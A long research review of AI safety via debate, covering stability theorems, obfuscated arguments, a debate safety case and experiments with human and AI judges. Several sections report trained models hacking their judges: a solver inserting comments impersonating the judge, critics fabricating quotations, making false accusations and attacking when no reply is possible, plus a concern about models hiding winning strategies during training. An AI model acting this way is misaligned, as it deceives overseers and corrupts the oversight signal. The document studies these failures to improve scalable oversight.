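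The main restriction is on honest debaters. To be sure of her reward, Alice needs a stable decomposition, a way to divide the claim so that small errors in the sub-claims don't overturn it. A decomposition is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong whenever each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Without this condition, Bob could lie about the main claim and cover for it with errors in the sub-claims too small to lower his reward much. The condition protects soundness but reduces completeness somewhat, because Alice loses if she has only unstable arguments for a true claim.

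Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. The proof uses John von Neumann's method of correcting errors by majority vote. A judge would still need a reason to believe the evidence is independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open how often debaters could find such evidence in practice.

The first definition of stability used the probability of each sub-claim given the earlier ones, which caused the error in the main theorem. The corrected definition uses each sub-claim's overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol, which appeared in October in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026).

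Their example is an AI that does social science research and has to justify a statistical assumption. Everyone agrees that the assumption is acceptable if most of the papers in the field support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them, or two thirds, do. If there is no majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 1/4, of catching her in a lie. He doesn't need to know anything about the papers beforehand. But if Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the assumption, a single false claim is enough to overturn the majority, so Bob has to check all 50.

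The new rules use this difference. Alice breaks a claim into sub-claims and states an answer to each. Bob can then either show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers, in which case she loses immediately, or pick a sub-claim at random for the next round. After d rounds, a human judges the sub-claim they have reached.

Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, gives "too sensitive" an exact meaning. Each of Alice's answers gets a weight, chosen so that any set of errors large enough to overturn her conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest total weight of all her answers that meets this condition. Bob picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers have a total weight of at least 1, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

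| Alice's claim about 99 papers | Fewest false answers behind a false conclusion | Chance that a random check finds one | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 support it, and a majority is enough | 50 | 50/99 | about 2 |
| 66 support it, and a majority is enough | 17 | 17/66 | about 4 |
| 50 support it, and a majority is enough | 1 | 1/50 | 50 |
| All 99 support it, and all 99 are needed | 1 | 1/99 | 99 |

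This is the same ρ as in prover-estimator debate. The two conditions are equivalent, so both sets of rules cover the same questions.

Alice never loses if she is honest and has a suitable decomposition, but if she lies about the original claim, she loses a debate of d rounds with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever strategy she uses. With 99 sub-claims per round, ρ = 4 and five rounds, this bound is 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 debates give a 99% chance of catching her at least once. The full tree has 99^5 claims at the bottom, or about 9.5 billion.

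The new guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The rules can also handle 99 sub-claims at a time. In prover-estimator debate, the overhead factor for that many would exceed 10^89.

However, the theorem treats the final human judgement as correct by definition. If people misjudge even 1% of final claims, an honest Alice will lose about 47 of the 4,700 debates, and an Alice who hides her lies as well as possible will lose about 52. Chance alone moves these figures by about seven either way, so the judge couldn't tell the honest Alice from the dishonest one. Asking several people each time would help if their mistakes were independent, but not if they shared a bias.

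### The limit for black-box judgement

Li and colleagues also prove that these rules are close to the best possible. Suppose the argument has sensitivity at least ρ at every node. Even if Bob is honest, works with the judge, and they can both see Alice's entire tree of claims, the pair need on the order of ρ^d human judgements to tell a true conclusion from a false one. This count includes every judgement they look up, even those Bob predicts for himself. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, being right 90% of the time takes at least 820 judgements.

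The case of the 50 papers shows why. Suppose Bob and the judge have time to check only ten. However they choose, there is some paper they check with probability at most 1/5. If that paper is the one that doesn't support the assumption, they will miss it at least four times in five. The proof extends this idea to whole trees.

The result also applies to Barnes and Christiano's example from logic. At every step Alice offered two claims and needed both, so ρ was 2. Twenty rounds give 2^20, which is also the number of claims in her argument. So as long as human judgement is a black box, no method of choosing what to check would do much better than checking at random.

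The black-box assumption is essential, because the methods behind IP = PSPACE avoid such limits when the computation is exactly defined. Nobody has an exact definition of human judgement, so Li and colleagues think it implausible that these methods could work for people, though they leave open whether a milder relaxation of the assumption might help. They also suggest using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which their own rules ignore.

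Research on proofs with a single prover has run into the same limit. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful, and they try to use only one model. They cite an earlier impossibility result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, which shows that if an answer depends on many black-box judgements all being right, a judge who faces a single prover has to check every one. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the answer stays the same when a small fraction of the judgements are wrong, which is a special case of low sensitivity. They argue that this is a natural requirement, since human judgement is error-prone and an answer that a few slips could reverse means little. Their other method doesn't need this assumption, but it works only if the black box has a rigid algebraic structure. A database can be given that structure,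 but there's no reason to expect human opinions to have it.

### Did the proofs solve the problem?

Barnes commented on the prover-estimator rules in June 2025, under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. The technical work impressed her, but she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title, which implies that the rules avoid obfuscation, a bit misleading.

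Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case described below, asked Barnes why. He suggested that perhaps she had known all along that obfuscation threatens only completeness, in which case most other people who knew of the problem should still change their minds, or that perhaps she thought Bob's refutations would require too many resources in practice. Barnes answered that she had always seen it as a completeness problem, since a judge could already get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was telling which of those arguments were honest, and she didn't think the new rules solved the examples in the original post.

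The physics puzzles support her view. Judges of those debates often had to be at least 99% sure of a step before they could side with the honest player, so the honest arguments weren't stable either. Under the new rules both sides' arguments would fail, and the judge would learn nothing about icebergs. The October 2026 rules don't change this, because they cover the same questions. The proofs did make progress, because a judge no longer has to recognise an obfuscated argument to be safe from it, and Alice can work out in advance which of her arguments will count.

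Another reader, Thomas Kwa, asked for an example of a claim with no stable argument. Barnes replied that the definition seemed to exclude any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. The corrected definition allows such arguments, but with ρ equal to the number of sub-claims, so debating them takes at least as much work as checking everything. Irving added that Alice must also know the answer to every sub-claim. Otherwise, she could rewrite almost any problem in an algebraic form that has plenty of independent evidence but that no debater could work with.

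Barnes saw two remaining hopes. The first was that obfuscation might be rare in practice. Her recipe for building obfuscated arguments had turned the RSA example into a general threat, but she thought it plausible that the recipe would fail, given "relatively weak assumptions about the structure of the debaters' knowledge". The honest players in her experiments might also have done better with more independent lines of evidence. However, she thought it easy to find cases where no compact and stable argument exists, such as Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate a language without ever seeing a translation.

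Her second hope was for rules for determining whether the debaters would know where to look for a flaw if there were one. A mathematician can often see at once that a proposed lemma is false, even in a long proof, but nobody can see which range contains a factor of RSA-2048. Sensitivity doesn't capture this difference, because a long proof is as sensitive as a false claim about factors: one bad step ruins either.

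Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. He wanted more debates between people, and sets of questions designed to provoke obfuscation, because he thought the experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect it. Pfau proposed one such set, in which the debaters see a textbook proof that the judge doesn't see, and argue about whether it uses a certain theorem. A dishonest debater can make up another correct proof, so the honest one has to argue from what makes a proof natural. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like in that case.

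A commenter called Gurkenglas asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theorem assumes the two have the same knowledge and similar computing power, as two copies of one model would. If Alice is a much stronger model, she can make arguments Bob can't defend against.

### A safety case with blank boxes

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. In May 2025, a month before the prover-estimator rules came out, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) drafted one called *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. It covers a system that does AI research inside the company that built it. The system works in an offline data centre for about twelve hours at a time, sends out something like a research paper, and is then reset.

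The case rests on four claims. Training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies. Debaters this close to their best strategies rarely give wrong answers. The error rate stays low after training because debate and retraining continue while the system is in use. A few errors can't cause a disaster in this setting.

Obfuscation threatens the second claim. UK AISI imagine a computation, far too large to run, that follows every branch of a debate and asks a human about each. The sketch calls for a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as this computation. The computation's own answers must also stay true despite small errors, which is again a stability requirement. UK AISI had no evidence for this and left the box blank.

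Even a perfect solution to obfuscation would leave other gaps. Models could still avoid winning strategies during training so that developers don't reinforce them. One commenter argued that a full solution to this would contain most of the difficulty of alignment itself. The human answers could also be systematically biased, a problem Charlie Steiner raised under the prover-estimator post, where Irving called it a big issue. And because the prover-estimator rules have no cross-examination, a debater can again use one word in two senses, as the dishonest player did with "the iceberg".

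UK AISI concluded that the argument "isn't that strong with current techniques". The October 2026 theorem could now supply much of the proof the sketch requires. It can't supply the part on stability, which needs evidence about how often real research questions have an argument that survives small errors.

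## Experiments on whether debate helps a judge

Only experiments can show how often real questions have arguments that survive small errors. Most experiments on debate have tested a simpler question, whether a judge who reads a debate picks the right answer more often. With one partial exception, the debaters in these studies were people or AI models that nobody had trained to win debates. The results therefore show how useful a debate is to its reader, but not what a model would learn if developers rewarded it for winning.

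### Judges who can't read the story

Debate experiments need a judge who knows less than the debaters, and the easiest way to arrange this is to hide information from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did this with science fiction stories. They took hard comprehension questions from a dataset called QuALITY and kept one right and one wrong answer to each. Two debaters read the story and each defended one of the answers. The judge saw only the passages that the debaters quoted. Stories averaged about 28,000 characters, and each debater could quote up to 250 characters per turn, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and chose when to end the debate. Twelve of the 19 participants came from New York University's debate team.

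Michael and colleagues compared debate with what they call consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert who defends the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. They meant this as a worst-case version of training on human approval, in which the model can argue for any answer and nobody contradicts it.

Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% of the time after consultancies with people. Dishonest human consultants fooled them in 40% of cases. But when GPT-4 played the experts, judges were right about equally often after debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). GPT-4 was bad at misleading the judges who consulted it, who were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%).

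In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Ansh Radhakrishnan tried the same kind of question with models based on Claude 2. Each debater made one statement without seeing the other's. The judge model was right 73.1% of the time, compared with 67.2% for a model that saw only the question and the two answers. This result is the partial exception, because the 73.1% is an average over many debaters, some of which Radhakrishnan had trained to be persuasive. Training the judge as well raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

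Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported the most encouraging results, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They also hid QuALITY stories from the judge, but used a stronger debater, GPT-4-Turbo, and kept the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each statement.

| Help the judge gets | AI judge is right | Human judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
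| Debate | 76% | 88% |

People who can read the stories get about 89% of such questions right, so debate nearly made up for not having read them. Khan and colleagues also found that the judge was right more often when the debaters were more persuasive, because extra skill helped the honest side more than the dishonest side. With more persuasive consultants, the judge was right less often. This is direct evidence for the central claim behind debate, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when the refutation can be found in a short story.

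### When nothing is hidden

A judge may do better after such a debate because they learned to tell good arguments from bad ones, or only because the debate supplied text they were missing. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) separated these explanations using 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, everyone saw the same material, and the debaters' only advantage was running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a stronger model than most of the judges.

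Debate beat consultancy on every type of question. But Kenton and colleagues also had the judge models answer alone, which is a harder baseline to beat. When there was a hidden article, debate beat answering alone for all but the weakest judge, though simply giving the judge the article worked better still. When there was no hidden article and the questions were text only, the results were mixed:

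- GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference.
- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with debate.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, also did worse.

Consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, because a judge who always trusts the consultant will then be right only 50% of the time, however much the consultant knows. Kenton and colleagues therefore also ran "open" versions, in which the strong model chooses its own answer. On the text questions with nothing hidden, it chose correctly 84% of the time, so a judge who always trusted it would score 84%. In open debate, a second debater has to oppose whatever answer the first one chose.

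Giving the strong model an opponent made the judge slightly more likely to reject its correct answers and much more likely to reject its wrong ones. Overall accuracy was no better than in open consultancy, but the errors would do less harm in training because the judge approved fewer wrong answers.

### Critics that know more than the judge

The evidence from 2026 is more mixed, even within one group. In February, Elasky and Nakasako of Palaestra Research reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons on programming problems and visual puzzles. Debate did worst when both debaters proposed wrong solutions. In these cases, a judge based on GPT-5-nano gave correct verdicts on 62% of programming problems after consultancy but only 11% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident debaters answer each other's objections and concluded that one of them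 had to be right.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) then dropped the format with two solutions. In May, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, they tested a version in which a strong model proposes one solution and a copy of it, the critic, says whether it agrees. A weaker model from the same family judges whether the solution is correct. They compared this with open consultancy, where the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic.

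They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. If 61% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is right 61% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.38. Debate raised the score for three of five pairs of models:

| Task | Debater and judge | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
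| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.74 |

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal that they rewrote in June, describes the same study as the paper, so the two are not independent evidence. The post adds mathematics problems, and with these included, debate helped the judge in five of eight comparisons. It attributes the pattern to a "capabilities threshold" below which a judge does not benefit from debate.

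Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of its puzzles alone and still benefited from debate, whereas gpt-oss-20B could solve 59% of its programming problems and didn't. Elasky and colleagues conclude that, for debate to help, the critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. The gpt-oss judge checked solutions in 67% to 82% of the consultancy verdicts they reviewed, but in only 16% to 31% of the debate verdicts, where it mostly summarised what the critic had said.

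A threshold is still possible, because the puzzles are much harder than the programming problems. Among the three judges tested on programming, the one that benefited was also the best programmer. Five pairs of models are too few to decide between the explanations, and Elasky and colleagues call theirs a hypothesis.

The mathematics results also look weaker against a different baseline. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.68 after consultancy and 0.75 after debate, which counts as one of the five improvements. But it also scored 0.75 when it saw the solution with no arguments, so debate only avoided the harm that the consultant's arguments did.

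A commenter on the post who had worked on earlier debate experiments worried that macro-F1 might favour debate. The team replied with plain accuracy figures, which also rose, by 8 to 11 percentage points, for the three pairs that had improved. The commenter also objected that nobody in this set-up has a reason to deceive the judge, so it is more like a grader with an assistant than a debate. The team agreed that their version is not adversarial.

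They also found that almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Adding rebuttals changed very few verdicts. Kenton and colleagues had likewise found no significant difference between one round and three. These judges are getting a useful second opinion, but the theory of debate relies on a long exchange that narrows a disagreement to something the judge can check.

### People with mistaken beliefs

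Judges in the story experiments had no opinion beforehand. By contrast, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used topics on which people could easily be wrong, such as whether supersonic airliners ever existed. The study included five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three turns of up to 100 words each, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. Judges answered before and after reading the debate.

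People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The rise is statistically significant, but the final score could still be the result of guessing. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 people were right after the debate, and 92 people tossing coins would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The nine-point gap between the final scores for debate and consultancy could also be chance, since a gap that large in either direction would turn up about one time in four with groups of this size.

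Other results from the same study make a real benefit more likely. A larger group went from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading debates, and discussing them with each other afterwards added nothing. Combining several people's verdicts and giving more weight to confident ones produced the best human result, 65.3%.

Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (not quite a significant change), and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also instructed some AI judges to hold a mistaken belief about the topic, and the judges rarely gave it up after a debate. But the instructions told them both to keep their assigned view and to change it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so this result may reflect how models follow instructions more than the effect of debate.

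The paper's title could be misleading, because most of the "weaker" AI judges had far more knowledge of these topics than the people did. GPT-5.2 was right more often before the debate than people were after it, so it had much less room to improve.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reported better results for AI judges on disputed claims about COVID-19 and climate. Debate worked better than consultancy for every kind of judge tested. AI judges with human-like personas were more accurate than the human judges, who were right 70.1% of the time. Whether an AI model can stand in for a human judge therefore seems to depend a lot on the topic and the instructions it gets.

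### What a test of obfuscation would need

None of these studies set out to test the obfuscated arguments problem. The conditions that Barnes and Christiano gave in 2020, together with a standard that Barnes proposed in 2025, imply that a proper test would need:

- a false answer that someone can defend with a long argument containing only a few flaws
- debaters who know that the answer is false but don't know where the flaws are
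- honest arguments for true answers that are about as long and as easy to ruin
- very high reliability as the measure of success, instead of an improvement over a baseline

Without the third condition, a judge could do well by distrusting anything long. The table compares the main studies with the list and includes the physics arguments that revealed the problem.

| Study | Long false argument with few flaws | Debaters can't find the flaws | Honest arguments as long and fragile | Result after debate |
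|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and Christiano | Yes | Yes, as far as they could tell | Yes | Not measured |
| Michael and colleagues | No | No | No | 84% right |
| *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* | No | No | No | 73% right, or 78% with a trained judge |
| Khan and colleagues | No | No | No | 88% right (people), 76% (AI) |
| Kenton and colleagues, nothing hidden | Only by accident | Unknown | Not matched | About the same as answering alone |
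| Elasky and colleagues | Only by accident | Perhaps sometimes | Not matched | Macro-F1 of 0.74 to 0.91 |
| Carro and colleagues | No | No | No, both sides were brief | 58% right (people) |

Debate has produced its best results on reading tasks, where the honest debater can usually expose a misrepresentation of the story by quoting a sentence or two. Judges in Michael and colleagues' debates saw only 3.5% of the story on average, and that was usually enough. An obfuscated argument is dangerous because the honest debater has no such passage to point to, so reading tasks are among the worst tests of obfuscation. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to cases where debaters can show the judge verified evidence, since otherwise a dishonest debater could just invent a different story.

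Michael and colleagues also use the word "obfuscating", but with a different meaning. They attribute 52% of the errors in human consultancies to consultants "obfuscating the relevant evidence", by which they mean withholding important passages. By contrast, a debater who uses an obfuscated argument can show the judge everything and still win.

In programming problems, the equivalent of a decisive quotation is a single input that produces the wrong output, which proves that the program is wrong even if nobody can find the bug. In Elasky and colleagues' debates, critics used such inputs, and on the visual puzzles they pointed to grids that didn't fit the proposed rule. Also, a proposer with a wrong solution had usually made a mistake, whereas obfuscation requires someone to defend an answer that both sides know is false. Elasky and colleagues write that the obfuscation concern "does not directly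 apply" to their set-up.

Kenton and colleagues' questions without a hidden article come a little closer. In the logical reasoning set, the wrong answers were altered versions of correct ones, which resembles planting a flaw in a sound argument. But nothing stopped the debaters from finding the alteration. On the hard science questions, a debater may sometimes have produced an argument that its opponent couldn't fault, but this would look like any other lost debate in the accuracy figures.

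### Why a better average isn't enough

Irving and Barnes both complained that later experiments were too weak to detect obfuscation, partly because the samples were small. If dishonest debaters could use obfuscation successfully on one question in twenty, a judge's accuracy would fall by at most five percentage points. The 84% accuracy that Michael and colleagues reported comes from 154 debates and has a margin of error of about six points, which is larger than that drop.

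Barnes wanted well-trained, well-informed judges who engage deeply with each debate, and a high standard for success, partly for practical reasons. Detecting a small improvement over a baseline takes many debates, so each one gets few resources and is therefore shallow. When the standard is near-perfect reliability, researchers can learn from a few failures. If a method were right 99% of the time, two or more failures in ten debates would happen less than once in 200 such experiments. Ten careful debates could therefore refute a claim of 99% reliability, although confirming one would still take hundreds.

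Errors in existing datasets would make even a perfect method look unreliable. Michael and colleagues estimate that mistaken or arguable answers in QuALITY limit measurable accuracy to about 92.5%. Elasky and Nakasako found broken tests in 171 of the 1,140 problems in a popular programming benchmark and had to clean it up before using it. A test of obfuscation needs a much more reliable answer key.

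As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have been designed to provoke obfuscated arguments. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tests a different weakness. Two AI debaters accuse different suspects in a detective story, and each opens with facts from the story that favour its own side. This can show whether the choice of facts sways a biased judge, but an obfuscated argument could defeat even an unbiased one.

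Pfau's suggested questions about textbook proofs would meet only some of the listed conditions. The experimenter would have to stop the debaters from quoting the hidden proof, or the experiment would become another reading task. Even then, the honest debater would know exactly where the opponent's invented proof departs from the textbook and would lack only a way to show it. Pfau wanted to find out how often people can build stable arguments, not whether a debater can hide a flaw from an equally able opponent.

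Factoring questions would meet the first two conditions almost automatically, and an experimenter who multiplied two secret primes would know the correct answers. The third condition is harder to meet, because the honest and dishonest arguments look too different. The physics trees met it, but someone had to write each one by hand.

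## Experiments that train AI debaters

Experiments that reward debaters for winning can show whether this training improves a model's answers and how the model learns to influence the judge.

The first attempts used stories that the judge couldn't read. In the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, training made the debaters win more often, but judges were not clearly more accurate with stronger debaters. The plan behind that work allowed debates to end undecided, so that a judge facing an obfuscated argument wouldn't have to pick a side. The experiments didn't test this, because the judge always had to choose one of two answers.

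Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, got a clearer result with the small model Llama 3 8B. It debated copies of itself and learned to prefer speeches that raised the judge's confidence in its side. This made the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, 4 percentage points more accurate, while training a lone consultant did not. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story. Their rebuttals seemed to matter little, though, since the judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading two consultants who hadn't seen each other's arguments.

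Both studies assigned the debaters their answers, so half of them had to defend a wrong one. Such experiments can't show whether debate training improves the answers a model chooses for itself, though experiments in 2026 could.

### Mathematics with a weaker judge

The most thorough test so far is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026), in which Google DeepMind trained a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. In the simplest version, the model plays Alice, who writes a solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judges eight times whether her final answer is correct, and her reward is the share of verdicts in her favour. In the debate version, Bob, who is the same model with different instructions, writes a critique of her solution before the judging, and his reward is the remaining share. The judge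 doesn't change during training.

Kenton and colleagues knew the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy, except in a third version that rewarded Alice directly for being right. That version gave a rough upper limit.

Without Bob, Alice learned to hack the judge. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She began adding comments to her solutions that were written as if by the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions had such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

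In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 through 9 to a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is finished before lunch. In how many orders could the remaining letters be typed after lunch? Alice assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch and answered 128. She added remarks such as "Bob can't find flaws", and the judge accepted her answer. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. Including those cases gives 704.

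With Bob in the game, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

| What Alice's reward depends on | Her best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge, after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

Debate thus closed 2.1 points of a 4.7-point gap, or about 45%. The published error margins allow anything from about 15% to 75%, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes the margins too narrow, because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The figure for true answers comes from a single training run, which adds to the uncertainty.

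On the other hand, comparing the best accuracies favors the judge working alone, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when accuracy had peaked and would probably train past that point. Avoiding the later decline therefore matters more than the two extra points.

The judge was weaker than the trained Alice, but it could still solve 66.7% of the new problems unaided. The two were also similar, since both are Gemini models. A person supervising a far more capable AI system might fail in other ways.

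### Keeping the critic in check

These results depended on limiting Bob's critiques to 50 to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critiques kept getting longer, the judge believed them, and Bob soon won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that accuracy collapsed in those runs. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

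The limit didn't make Bob honest. His instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. But Bob got more reward whenever the judge rejected Alice's answer, right or wrong, so by the end he rarely conceded. He complained about skipped steps and quibbled over wording, for instance over whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. When he was allowed 150 words, he also resorted to bold type and emphatic language.

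Some of Bob's critiques were exactly the kind that the theory of debate requires. In one problem, Alice had to find the minimum of an expression. Her answer was about 15.86, less than 1% below the true value of about 15.97. Bob showed in under 100 words that the case she relied on was impossible, and the judge correctly ruled against her.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton mostly don't mind if Bob lies. Users will see only Alice's first answer, so Bob's job is to make her solutions as hard to attack as possible. He has an advantage because he sees her solution before he writes, while she must prepare for any critique he might choose. They consider this advantage partly desirable because it holds Alice to a high standard. They are less comfortable with a judge that Bob can influence by shouting, and they worry that the word limit may also prevent him from explaining subtle errors.

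The problem got worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then bluffed routinely, making up quotations from Alice's solution and falsely accusing her of misreading the question. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and brought her accuracy nearly back to what it had been with the normal judge and no reply. But her replies were also poor examples of honest debate, full of capital letters and accusations against Bob.

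### Better answers from a worse judge

Another group reported a similar experiment in July 2026, using Qwen3-30B models as debaters and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. One debater proposed a solution to a competition mathematics problem and the other criticised it. The proposals became more accurate during training, and their final accuracy was between that of a model trained only on the judge's approval and that of a model trained on true answers.

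However, the judge increasingly rejected correct proposals. The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly, even correct ones. In a longer version where the critic spoke last, it first agreed with the proposal, then attacked it in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer respond.

A judge whose verdicts are too inaccurate to rely on can still be useful for training, which is why answers could improve as the judge deteriorated. Training compares several answers to the same question, so a correct answer only has to do better than a wrong one. Suppose 60% of proposals are correct, and the judge accepts 10% of the correct ones and 2% of the wrong ones. It is right only about 45% of the time, whereas approving everything would make it right 60% of the time. But it accepts correct answers at five times the rate of wrong ones, which is enough to teach the proposer.

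The published comparison uses one training run per set of rules. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems. They think this is why the other group capped the model's hidden reasoning, which left room for improvement that a less restricted model might not have had.

### Does the critic need training?

Training runs are expensive, so some researchers approximate them by generating many answers and favouring those that win. Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on debate, used this method on 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs in Lean. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longest version, 20 replies to each critique. This cost about $500 per question. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged the results.

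The method simulates drawing n solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and keeping the one with the highest score. If the N solutions are ranked from 1 (lowest score) to N (highest), the solution with rank r has this chance of selection:

*(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n*

With 50 solutions, the one the judge rates highest has a 2% chance of being chosen when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. Raising n therefore acts like stronger training to please the judge. Reversing the ranking in the same formula favours the critiques that lower a solution's score most.

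On programming problems, selecting solutions to please the judge made them less accurate. Adding a critique stopped this, and adding a reply raised accuracy further. Replies also helped on the puzzles but hurt on the Lean proofs. On the programming problems and puzzles, debate worked better than giving the solver extra thinking time, so its benefit didn't come only from the extra text.

Selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference to accuracy. Arcadia Alignment calls this result inconclusive, because the sample was small and the estimates become noisier as selection gets stronger. According to a follow-up comment under the post, averaging the judge's scores over many critiques helped a lot, but picking the most damaging ones did little, except on programming problems when the solver could reply.

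Selecting critiques for their effect on the judge can favor critiques that contain errors, as one of the published examples shows. A program was supposed to calculate how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point in a star-shaped network, but it used the wrong formula. The judge put the program's chance of being right at 59% after one critique and at zero after a more damaging one. The more damaging critique tested the formula on three points in a row, starting from the middle, and gave the right answer as 4 and the program's answer as 6. The right answer is actually 5, because the first step always reaches one end, and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average.

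Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, consider it essential to train the critic, Bob, alongside Alice. In their preliminary runs, using a critic that didn't learn was no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse.

The two findings may be compatible. Arcadia Alignment's method selects answers separately for each question, so it can't spread a trick that works on every question, such as Alice's impersonation of the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that learning to persuade a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics. They suggest this is because a judge has the same weaknesses whatever the problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. A fixed critic might therefore be good enough at first but fall behind after long training.

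### A prover and an estimator that barely learned

None of these experiments used the prover-estimator rules. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Harvard students Guan and Hou tried to train models to follow them. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, and debated answers to questions about long stories. Larger models, including GPT-5-mini, decided which claims were true.

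The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear trend, and the prover hardly changed from its starting point. Models with three and eight billion parameters gave similar results. In a transcript from the three-billion model, the prover broke its claim into sub-claims that had little to do with it, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, although it had access to the story.

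Guan and Hou describe the failure as structural, meaning that rewards which favour honesty in theory don't produce it under ordinary training. They explicitly deny that scale explains the failure, but the limitations they list include small models, shallow debates and the lack of any measure of obfuscation. They also write that the transcript suggests a need for more advanced models. Model ability matters here because a prover has to be able to write a relevant sub-claim before it can learn whether honesty is rewarded.

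Their set-up also differs from the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed:

- Guan and Hou trained the estimator to match the larger models' verdicts on the sub-claims, so the game was no longer zero-sum.
- Those verdicts covered earlier claims too, not only the last one.
- The estimator was the same size as the prover, although in theory it needs more computing power.
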